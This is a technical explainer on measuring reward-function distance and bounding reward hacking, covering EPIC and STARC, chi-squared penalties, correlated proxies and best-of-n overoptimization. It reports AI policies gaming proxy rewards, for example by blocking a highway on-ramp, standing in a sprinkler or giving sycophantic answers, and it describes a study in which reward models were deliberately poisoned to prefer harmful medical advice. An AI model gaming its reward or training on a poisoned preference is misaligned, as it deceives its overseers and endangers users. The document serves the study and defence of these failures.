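If no reward is larger than M in absolute value, returns lie between −100M and 100M, so regret can't exceed 200M. The root-mean-square reward ‖R‖ is at most M, and it equals M if every reward is either M or −M. In that case, the bound drops below 200M only when d is less than 200/648,000, or about 0.0003, which requires a correlation above about 0.9999998 between the two canonical rewards.

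A sparse reward has a smaller norm, which makes the bound slightly tighter. If one transition out of 405 gives 1 and the others give 0, ‖R‖ is about 0.05 and returns range from 0 to 100. The bound is then informative only when d is below 0.003, which corresponds to a correlation above about 0.99998.

Changing γ doesn't affect whether the bound is below the largest possible regret, because both grow with 1/(1−γ). When ‖R‖ = M, the bound is below that maximum only if d < 1/(8K). K is at least 1, so even if the coverage distribution perfectly matched the optimal policies, the distance would have to be below 0.125, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.97.

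Some of this slack is avoidable. The proof by Gleave and colleagues converts a root-mean-square difference into an average absolute difference and then multiplies by K. Multiplying before converting gives a tighter bound. Each transition is at most K times as likely under a policy as under the coverage distribution, so the average squared difference is at most K times as large under the policy, and the root-mean-square difference is at most √K times as large. This replaces K with √K, which is about 20 in the grid, and raises the threshold from 0.0003 to 0.006.

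That still corresponds to a correlation of 0.9999. In experiments by Gleave and colleagues, the best learned reward was 0.026 from the true one. Such small distances are also hard to measure. In one of their simple tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for EPIC were 0.002 wide on average, several times the original threshold of 0.0003.

In continuous environments, Gleave and colleagues replace K with a measure of roughly how far the transitions in the coverage distribution would have to move to match the policy's. This adds a term to the bound that doesn't shrink with d. If rewards change by at most 1 per unit of distance and the transitions have to move by 0.1 on average at every step, the extra term is 160‖R‖ at γ = 0.99, even when d is zero. A separate proof shows that regret does go to zero with d if the coverage distribution includes all transitions, but it doesn't give a rate.

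### STARC's constants

Skalse and colleagues prove that the constants U and L exist but don't give their values, because several steps rely on general facts that don't specify the factors involved, such as that any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to a constant factor. These factors depend on the environment.

U is easy to calculate for the STARC distance that divides each canonical reward by the gap between its best and worst achievable returns, then takes the largest difference, d, on any transition. Skalse and colleagues prove that this normalization is valid. A policy's two standardized returns differ by at most d/(1−γ), so by the usual three-step argument the regret is at most 2d/(1−γ) times the range of true return. U is therefore 2/(1−γ), or 200 when γ is 0.99.

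The bound is tighter than it looks, because dividing by the range of returns makes the standardized rewards very small. Suppose there is one state, with two actions worth 1 and 0. The canonical rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, and dividing by the range of 100 gives 0.005 and −0.005. The opposite reward function is at a distance of 0.01, which gives a bound of 2. The actual loss is 1, the whole range, so the bound is too large by only a factor of two. However, finding the best and worst returns requires training two policies on each reward, which the distance was meant to avoid.

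The lower constant, L, can be tiny. Suppose a program makes a choice, and one run in a thousand then leads to an emergency, where it makes another choice. Each choice has a right answer worth 1 and a wrong answer worth 0. The proxy reward is correct for the ordinary choice but swaps the two values in the emergency. A STARC distance based on Euclidean length gives both choices equal weight, so it puts the proxy about 0.71 from the true reward, as far as two unrelated rewards. But switching to a policy that the proxy rates at least as highly loses at most 0.2% of the range of true return, so L is at most about 0.003 here.

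### Do the distances predict regret?

To test this, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, where each action typically has about five possible next states. For each environment, they made 16 pairs of random reward functions and compared the first in each pair with 16 reward functions spaced evenly along the line from the first to the second. They used the resulting 49,152 comparisons to test 223 pseudometrics built from different canonicalizations and norms.

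| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between raw rewards | 0.304 |
| Euclidean distance after dividing each reward by its length | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with Euclidean norms | 0.856 |
| STARC with sums of absolute values | 0.873 |

Removing scale brings the largest improvement, followed by removing shaping. Also removing redistribution, STARC's main theoretical advantage over EPIC, adds less.

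Some of that last improvement comes from how Skalse and colleagues set up EPIC. They used uniform distributions over states and actions, even though about five-sixths of the transitions in these environments are practically impossible. Gleave and colleagues advise leaving such transitions out of the coverage distribution. When Skalse and colleagues weighted transitions by their probability, EPIC's canonicalization reached a correlation of 0.823 with Euclidean norms, which closes more than half of the gap with STARC. The highest correlation in the study, 0.876, came from a distance that isn't a STARC distance, because it doesn't remove redistribution. It also uses a probability-weighted norm, which Skalse and colleagues suggest may have a similar effect to removing redistribution.

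STARC's clearer advantage is that it is hard to misconfigure. With a normalization step, its correlation stays between 0.707 and 0.873 whichever norms are used. With EPIC's canonicalization, the range is 0.052 to 0.830. The 0.052 comes from normalizing with a norm that gives almost no weight to impossible transitions, then measuring distance with one that weights them fully.

I would not read too much into the absolute values.

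The regret in this study covers only the optimal policies of the two rewards, whereas STARC's theorems cover all pairs of policies. Spacing the rewards along a line also makes the test easier, because distance and regret both tend to grow along the line, so any sensible distance will correlate somewhat with regret. A correlation of 0.873 leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. It also doesn't show how high regret gets among the closest pairs, which a developer who screens rewards by distance would want to know.

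### An estimate of 0.9 for a distance of zero

In large environments, developers have to estimate STARC distances from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this in Reacher, the simulated robot arm from the DARD experiments. They trained a neural network to estimate a random policy's expected return, used its estimates to canonicalize the rewards, and compared four rewards with the true one. They didn't halve the distance, so opposite rewards should be 2 apart and unrelated ones about 1.41.

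| Reward compared with the true one | Correct distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random potential shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a weaker pull toward a second target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the one for an equivalent reward is almost half the maximum. Skalse and colleagues think noise is the likely reason, because the estimate adds up absolute values, so all noise counts as positive. That would explain why the first estimate is too high, but not why the last is too low. Independent noise in the two canonical rewards would explain both errors, because it pulls every estimate toward 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. If noise made up 40% of the variance of each canonical reward, equivalent rewards would appear 0.89 apart and opposite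 ones 1.79.

Skalse and colleagues argue that the errors don't matter much for ranking rewards. This is reasonable if the errors are about the same size for every reward. But large potentials probably make returns harder to estimate, so a good reward with heavy shaping could rank below a worse one without shaping.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that estimating the returns of a fixed policy is iterative and can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which somewhat defeats the purpose of comparing rewards directly.

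### Learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on learned rewards in PointMaze, where a program moves a point around a wall to a goal. They trained one reward model by regression on the true reward's values and another on comparisons between short runs. They trained two more by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a policy imitates an expert while the reward model learns to tell the two apart. Then they trained policies from scratch on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

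Each distance was measured with three coverage distributions: runs of a random policy, runs of an expert policy, and runs that switch between the two. The table also includes Mirage, a reward designed to make the distances misleading.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
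| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC separates the good learned rewards from the bad ones, among the four tested, under every coverage distribution. It also separates them for the changed maze, even though all the transitions came from the original maze. Distance and regret also tracked each other closely while the reward models were training.

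EPIC doesn't rank the good rewards reliably. The comparison reward is about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward is, yet it produced better policies in the changed maze. Those policies also beat the ones trained on the true reward, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. No policy can earn a higher true return than an optimal policy for the true reward, so training on the true reward must have stopped short of the optimum. The experiment also can't show how large a distance is too large, because no learned reward had a distance between 0.1 and 0.4.

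Judging a reward by a policy that trained alongside it can be misleading. The policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as much as policies trained on the true reward. Only the new policies, which made different transitions, revealed that the rewards were bad.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) reports that, in a 10 × 10 grid, the EPIC distance between a reward learned from comparisons and the true reward began to increase after 400,000 steps of training. But longer training didn't seem to significantly affect how often new policies failed when trained on the learned reward. The paper suggests this is because, in such a small environment, the original policy either finds the optimum for the learned reward or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

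### Mirage

Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Policies trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Yet under the random and expert coverage distributions, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards were, because the random policy rarely reached that spot and the expert was even less likely to.

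This is consistent with EPIC's regret theorem, because a policy that heads for the mirage makes transitions that are very rare under those coverage distributions, so the density ratio is very large.

The mixture revealed the problem with Mirage because the expert's actions often moved the point around the wall and the random actions then moved it away from the goal. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions for this reason. But broad coverage alone isn't enough. They also tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions, including one that drew states and next states independently. Mirage had the smallest distance under all four, so it looked better than every learned reward under six of the seven distributions.

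The choice of distribution also affects the other distances. When runs were confined to a small square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance rose to 0.705, compared with 0.558 for the worst adversarial reward. An EPIC distance therefore means little unless the reader knows which coverage distribution was used to compute it.

Under the random policy, Mirage's wide confidence interval gave some warning. It ran from 0.003 to 0.035, a tenfold range, whereas the intervals for the learned rewards were within 1% of their estimates. Under the expert policy, Mirage's interval gave no warning because even its top was below 0.0001.

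Training a policy on Mirage reveals the problem because training, unlike random sampling, optimizes for high proxy reward. Gleave and colleagues point out that this test, too, covers only the transitions that the policy visits.

### Language model reward models

Few, if any, published studies seem to apply EPIC, DARD or STARC to the reward models used to train language models. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers these distances particularly suitable when a dataset contains true rewards, but human preference data records only which responses people preferred. Nyanhongo and colleagues mention benchmarks for language model rewards as a separate line of work.

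The nearest example is *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses CLIP, a neural network that scores how well an image matches a caption. A developer can describe a goal in words and use the score as a reward. For such a reward, the EPIC distance is a simple function of the correlation between CLIP's scores and the true reward. The paper states that if the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, the quality of the best policy for CLIP's reward depends entirely on this correlation. Mirage suggests that this claim is too strong. If one image that doesn't show the goal scored higher than all those that do, the correlation would hardly change, but the best policy might seek out that image instead of the goal.

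The distance would be easy to calculate for language models, since canonicalization only subtracts each prompt's average score. If the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9, the distance is about 0.22.

The bound is also tighter in this setting. Subtracting an average can't increase the root-mean-square score, so the factor of 16 becomes 4. K is also replaced by √K, so the regret is at most 4 · √K · ‖R‖ · d. But if true rewards are all M or −M, then at a distance of 0.22 the bound is informative only when K is below about 5, meaning that training makes no response more than about five times as likely as it is under the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution is the reference policy, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1, the best penalized policy can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

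When the true reward is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models with each other and trusting larger clusters more, because several methods reached a similar result. But reward models that agree can all leave out the same things, so a cluster is more convincing if its members learned from different data.

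## What if the rewards agree only on the data that was checked?

When developers check a reward model on a sample of responses, they measure its average error on that sample. If the trained policy often gives a badly scored response that was rare in the sample, an average error that was tiny on the sample can be large on the policy's responses.

### From the sample's error to the policy's error

Let e(y) be the proxy reward of response y minus its true reward. Let μ be the coverage distribution, from which the sample comes, and π the trained policy. The density ratio is w(y) = π(y)/μ(y). The policy's average error is the sum of π(y)e(y), which equals the average of w(y)e(y) over the coverage distribution. If K is the largest density ratio, then

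|average error under π| ≤ K · (average of |e| under μ)

The proof of EPIC's regret theorem uses the same step. It is wasteful when only a few responses have a ratio near K.

A second bound depends on all the ratios through the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the average of (w − 1)² over the coverage distribution, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same.

1. Going from μ to π changes the average error by the average of (w − 1)e over the coverage distribution.

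2. Since w − 1 averages to zero, subtracting a constant from e makes no difference. Subtract the average error, so that what remains of e also averages to zero.

3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. These are √χ² and the standard deviation of the error, so

rise in average error ≤ (standard deviation of e under μ) · √χ²

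χ² plus 1 equals the density ratio averaged over the policy's own responses, and this average is never more than K. This is why √K could replace K in the tighter version of EPIC's bound.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* gives a similar bound: the total error is at most the root-mean-square error times √(1 + χ²). It splits √(1 + χ²) into one part for prompts and one for responses. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the prompts in the sample but 10% of the prompts after deployment. The part for prompts is then √(0.1²/0.01 + 0.9²/0.99), or about 1.35. The part for responses depends on the single prompt where the policy has moved furthest, and can be much larger.

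### One overrated response in ten thousand

Suppose every response to a prompt has a true reward of 0, and the proxy scores them all correctly except one, which it scores at 10. The reference policy gives this response with probability 0.0001. The mean squared error is 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01, so the proxy looks accurate. If a developer checks 1,000 of the reference policy's responses, there is a 90% chance that the overrated one isn't among them, in which case the measured error is zero.

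Training with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of the overrated response by exp(10/β). At β = 1 the factor is about 22,000, and the best penalized policy gives the response with probability 0.69. At β = 2 the factor is 148 and the probability is 0.015.

Both bounds can be checked at β = 1. The policy's average error is 0.69 × 10, or 6.88 before rounding.

- The average absolute error under the reference policy is 0.001, and the largest density ratio is 6,878. Their product is 6.88.
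- The standard deviation of the error is 0.1, and χ² is about 4,730, so √χ² is 68.8. Their product is also 6.88.

The chi-squared bound is exact here because the error and the density ratio each take one value on the overrated response and another everywhere else. Each is therefore an increasing linear function of the other, which makes Cauchy–Schwarz an equality. Training on the proxy pushes toward this worst case, since overrating a response also raises its density ratio.

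The bounds are much looser if the error is spread out. Suppose the proxy is off by 0.1 on every response, too high on some and too low on others. The mean squared error is again 0.01, but no policy can have an average error above 0.1. For a policy with the same density ratios as before, the chi-squared bound still allows an average error of 6.88, and the density-ratio bound allows 688. A bound that uses only the mean squared error can't be tighter, because it must also hold when the error comes from the single overrated response.

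For the same reason, a developer can't tell from the mean squared error which β is safe. An error of 20 on a response with probability 0.000025 also gives a mean squared error of 0.01. But at β = 2, which was enough to contain the first error, the policy gives this response 36% of the time.

In the original example, every response is worth 0, so the policy loses no true reward, and the gain of 6.88 appears only in the proxy reward. If the overrated response is instead worth −1 and the proxy scores it at 9, the policy gives it 45% of the time at β = 1, and the average true reward falls by 0.45.

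Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the loss in the penalized objective. If V is the variance of the error under the coverage distribution, the loss is at most

K · V/(2β)

where K now covers the best penalized policies for the proxy, the true reward and every weighted average of the two. This has the same form as the earlier bound of ε²/(2β), with K times the variance in place of the squared worst-case error. In the example, at β = 1, the bound is 34 and the actual loss is 5.7, all of it from the KL penalty.

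### Choosing which responses to check

One remedy for a high density ratio is to check responses that training might make common. Dandapanthula and colleagues start with a set of plausible reward functions near the proxy and consider the best penalized policy for each one. For each response, they take the highest probability it has under any of these policies. They then scale these probabilities to add up to 1 and call the result the envelope distribution. It has the smallest possible worst-case density ratio for that set of rewards.

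Suppose that in the example with β = 1, the only plausible rewards are the proxy and the true reward. The overrated response has probability 0.69 under the proxy's best policy and 0.0001 under the true reward's, so its number is 0.69. The numbers for the other responses add up to about 1. The envelope therefore produces the overrated response with probability 0.69/1.69, or 41%, and ten labels are almost certain to include it.

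They also analyze a case with many bad responses. Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response 1% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 different ones. Each is worth −1, the proxy scores it at +1, and β is 0.1. Their theorem implies that after 186,000 labels on the reference policy's responses, the trained policy still gives a bad response at least 73% of the time, with 95% probability. About 20,000 labels from the envelope are enough to make bad responses rarer than one in a million, with 95% probability. The theorem assumes that each label corrects the score of only one response. A real reward model generalizes from its labels, so it would probably need fewer.

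In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a simple sycophancy task, correcting the proxy with labels on the original model's responses left reward hacking in place, while using labels on envelope samples reduced it. But the method requires a model trained on the uncorrected proxy, or a good approximation of one, to find out which responses it favors. It also assumes the true reward is in the plausible set, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge developers usually can't verify.

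### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using proxies that agree with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits is a positive number r. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

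One example is a traffic simulator in which a program controls a few of the cars. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, faster traffic means shorter commutes, so the two rewards are correlated. A policy trained on the proxy learns to stop a car on the highway on-ramp. Cars already on the highway can then keep up their speed, while the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive.

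Requiring a positive correlation excludes functions such as the negative of the true reward, which nobody would choose as a proxy. Using the reference policy as the threshold is more debatable, because if the reference policy is poor, a policy can severely exploit the proxy and still not count as hacking it.

Their main theorem follows from the chi-squared bound. Rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. What remains is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and its variance is 1 − r². By the chi-squared bound, moving to a new policy can raise the average of this part by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). The rest of the proxy's gain is r times the gain in true reward, so

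gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations. For tasks with many steps, χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures, scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose r is 0.9 and training raises the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.77 standard deviations. If χ² is 25, the theorem allows the true reward to have fallen slightly. With the χ² of 4,730 from the earlier example, the proxy reward would have to rise by 30 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement in the true reward.

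Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a training objective, the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The penalty is therefore weaker when the correlation is stronger. They also prove that a low mean squared error implies a high correlation. If the error is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9.

The difficulty is knowing r. In a variant of the earlier example, half of the ordinary responses are worth 1 and half −1, all scored correctly, and one response is still worth 0 but scored at 10. Here r is 0.995, and with the corresponding λ, the best policy gives the overrated response only 2% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.98. But a developer who estimates r from 1,000 of the reference policy's responses will probably see no errors and conclude that r is 1. They would then set λ to zero, and the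 resulting policy would give the overrated response every time.

### Which divergence, and of what?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for two changes to the usual KL penalty. The first is to use chi-squared divergence instead. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio minus 1. When the ratio is 6,878, its logarithm is only 8.8, so a policy can give very unusual responses without raising the KL divergence much.

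The second change is to compare occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. For a language model that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent. For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that essentially no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy.

To put numbers on their counterexample, suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance at each step of leaving a room to which it can't return. The true reward is 1 per step inside the room and −1 outside, while the proxy reward is −1 inside and 1 outside. The two rewards agree in other situations, which makes their overall correlation 0.5. With γ = 0.99, a policy that raises the chance of leaving to 2% gains 0.083 of proxy reward per step and loses the same amount of true reward. The KL divergence between the action probabilities averages only 0.0003 per step,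 so only a huge β would prevent the change. The occupancy measures differ much more, because the new policy spends more time outside. The penalty from the theorem is 0.145, which is more than the gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic simulator and four other settings. In one, the policy sets pandemic lockdown rules, and the proxy ignores their political consequences. In another, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy is based on the price of insulin. In the third, a robot waters tomatoes and gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The last setting is language model fine-tuning, where a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

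| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as actions |
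| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as actions |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five settings. Switching from penalties on actions to penalties on occupancy measures matters most in the insulin setting, where penalties on actions did slightly worse than no training. A policy can give a little less insulin at each step, which hardly changes its action probabilities but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

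The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker. Chi-squared did better in all four multi-step settings when the occupancy measure covered both states and actions. But when the measure covered states alone, KL did better in traffic and in the pandemic, and its −10.24 was the best pandemic result of any penalty. For the language model, the medians were close, but chi-squared was more reliable. A separate judge preferred the trained model to the reference model 52% to 54% of the time across the five chi-squared runs. With KL, the range was 12% to 54% because one run ended in reward hacking.

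These results are also somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best penalty weight required the true reward. The larger reward model is an imperfect stand-in for that reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on the model directly because they found that strong optimization could exploit it too.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This sounds intractable, but the worst case has a simple formula. Rescale the rewards as before, and let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward. The true reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part contributes rg. The policy's shift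 away from the reference has a squared size of χ², of which g² is in the direction of the proxy. In the worst case the uncorrelated part points directly against the rest of the shift, so

worst-case gain in true reward = rg − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

With r = 0.9, g = 2 and χ² = 9, the formula gives 0.83, compared with 0.77 from the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues. The difference is larger when most of the shift is in the direction of the proxy. At χ² = 4, for example, the figures are 1.8 and 1.25. The formula can't be improved without knowing more than r, since some reward function with that correlation attains it.

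Liu and colleagues compared their method with the chi-squared occupancy penalty in the same five settings. Returns are in standard deviations of the reward, with the reference policy's return set to 0.

| Setting | True reward, chi-squared penalty | True reward, robust method | Worst case, chi-squared penalty | Worst case, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
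| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The robust method has a better worst case in all five settings, but a lower true reward in three of them. Some of its advantage comes from better estimates of the density ratio. The discriminator, a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behavior apart, estimates this ratio, and Liu and colleagues trained it for longer with the robust method. Training it for longer with the chi-squared penalty as well improved that penalty's worst case for insulin from −27.5 to −8.8.

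All the worst cases are below zero, so none of these policies is guaranteed to beat the reference policy, although nearly all of them did. The worst-case figures also exclude behavior that the reference policy never shows, and the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be for that behavior. A worst case of −19,600 alongside an actual gain of 16.9 suggests that a correlation alone allows for reward functions that no one would want.

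Knowing more about the reward narrows the range. In a variant of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. In the worst case, policies trained this way gain 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. If the true reward includes a feature that training left out, the worst cases are losses of 0.12 and 0.17.

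The robust method is also sensitive to r. In the tomato task, where the reference policy earns about 6, training with r set to 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.2, while training with r set to 0.7 gave 0.2. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a set of true labels where possible, and otherwise starting with a moderate value of around 0.3 or 0.4.

### A reward model that prefers harmful advice

In the examples so far, the policy moves away from the responses that developers checked. A reward model can also fail because the checks included too few of the prompts it is later used on. If 1% of the comparisons in a test set are about medical advice, a reward model that gets all of them wrong loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. If a developer then uses it to train a medical assistant, it will rank almost every pair of responses incorrectly.

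In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) built reward models with this kind of failure. They fine-tuned each of two leading open reward models on 1,000 pairs of responses from a single domain, either medical or financial advice, with the harmful response labeled as better. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure. The harmful response says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department, and the sound one says a doctor should see the child that day.

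They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight domains, including law, careers and home safety. The original models never preferred the harmful response. The four fine-tuned models preferred it in 88% to 96% of pairs, or up to 98% according to the paper's breakdown by domain. Yet the fine-tuned models lost less than 5.5 points on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. The two based on Llama fell from 83.8 to about 79, still above the unmodified Qwen model's 77.9.

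To check that the harmful labels were responsible, Puri and Prakash also trained models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was labeled as preferred. Those models preferred the harmful response in only 7% to 10% of the test pairs.

Scores on the benchmark's safety questions fell by 7 to 12 points, more than the overall scores did, so a developer who looked at each category separately might have noticed a warning sign. But the models still got more than 80% of those questions right. Puri and Prakash infer that the models had learned to prefer plausible but harmful advice rather than harm in general.

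This was deliberate sabotage, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training produces such a reward model. Such sabotage matters most for developers who download reward models from public sites and rely on published benchmark scores. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on any of the altered models, so we don't yet know how much of the harmful preference a language model would pick up.

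## What does stronger optimization do to the guarantee?

A reward model's errors do more damage as optimization gets stronger, even if the errors stay the same, because the policy gives overrated responses more often. Best-of-n sampling is the easiest method to analyze because it involves no training. A developer draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

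### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n samples. The chance of that is at most n times the response's probability under the reference policy, so the density ratio between best-of-n and the reference policy is at most n, and the proxy's average absolute error grows at most n-fold. If the proxy is off by 0.01 on average over the reference policy's responses, it is off by at most 1 on average over best-of-100's responses.

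The growth can come close to this limit. In the earlier example, one response has probability 0.0001 and the proxy overrates it by 10, so the average error is 0.001. Best-of-100 returns this response whenever it is among the samples, which happens about 1% of the time, and the average error rises to 0.0995. At n = 10,000, the response is among the samples about 63% of the time, and the average error is 6.3, compared with a limit of 10.

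The maximum benefit grows much more slowly than the maximum error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that, when true rewards are normally distributed, even a developer who could select by true reward would gain at most √(2 log n) standard deviations from n samples. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 therefore raises the maximum benefit by 41%, from 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations, while the maximum error increases by a factor of 100.

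KL divergence also grows slowly with n. Suppose no two responses have the same proxy reward, and let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. The winner's u is below some value only if all n samples are below it, so the density ratio at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of log u over winners is −1/n, so the KL divergence is

log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

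This is 3.6 at n = 100 and 8.2 at n = 10,000.

### When is best-of-n optimal?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-n with any better policy π* that a developer might hope to match. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, and let C be the average density ratio over π*'s own responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then once n is somewhat larger than C, the regret relative to π* is at most about

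C/n + √n · ε

leaving out constants and a logarithm. The first term shrinks because a larger sample is likelier to contain a response as good as π*'s. The second grows because a larger sample is also likelier to contain a badly overrated one. The two are equal when n is (C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 10 and ε = 0.001, this is about 460 samples, and the sum is 0.04.

No method can guarantee regret below a constant times √C · ε, where √C · ε is 0.003 here. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't achieve this rate in general for any n. It can if the maximum density ratio of π* is moderate, because an n somewhat larger than that maximum is then enough. This condition is hard to meet for long responses, where the largest ratio can be enormous even if the average is small.

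Inference-time pessimism samples from the policy that is best under a chi-squared penalty. A separate parameter sets the strength of the penalty, so drawing more samples doesn't weaken it. The method reaches the best possible rate, and its regret bound doesn't get worse as the number of samples, n, grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while that of inference-time pessimism rose and then stayed level.

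*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues for measuring success by win rate instead of average reward, because reward models usually learn from comparisons and not from numerical scores. The win rate is how often the chosen response is truly better than a fresh one from the reference policy. By this measure, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier counterexamples depend on rare responses with very high rewards, which hardly affect the win rate.

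This argument is good for matters of style but poor for the drug-dose example, because a lethal answer and a clumsy sentence each count as one loss in the win rate.

The win rate can still fall if n is too large. Sriraman and Block suggest drawing N samples and returning a random one from the top 1/M of them by proxy reward. The density ratio then stays at or below about M, however large N is. With N = 10,000 and M = 100, this method returns the overrated response in the example above 1% of the time instead of 63%. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more popular.

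### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimized against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

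They found a different formula for each method relating the gold score to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The table gives their two formulas and the peaks, which we get by setting the derivative to zero. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how fast errors reduce the gain.

| Method | Gain in gold score | Value of d at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL divergence at which the gain is back to zero |
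|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | 4 times the peak's |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | exp(α/β − 1) | β · exp(α/β − 1) | 7.4 times the peak's |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25. A better proxy with β = 0.1 would double the peak gain, but reaching it would take about 200 billion samples. With a good enough reward model, best-of-n becomes impractical long before more samples would lower the gold score.

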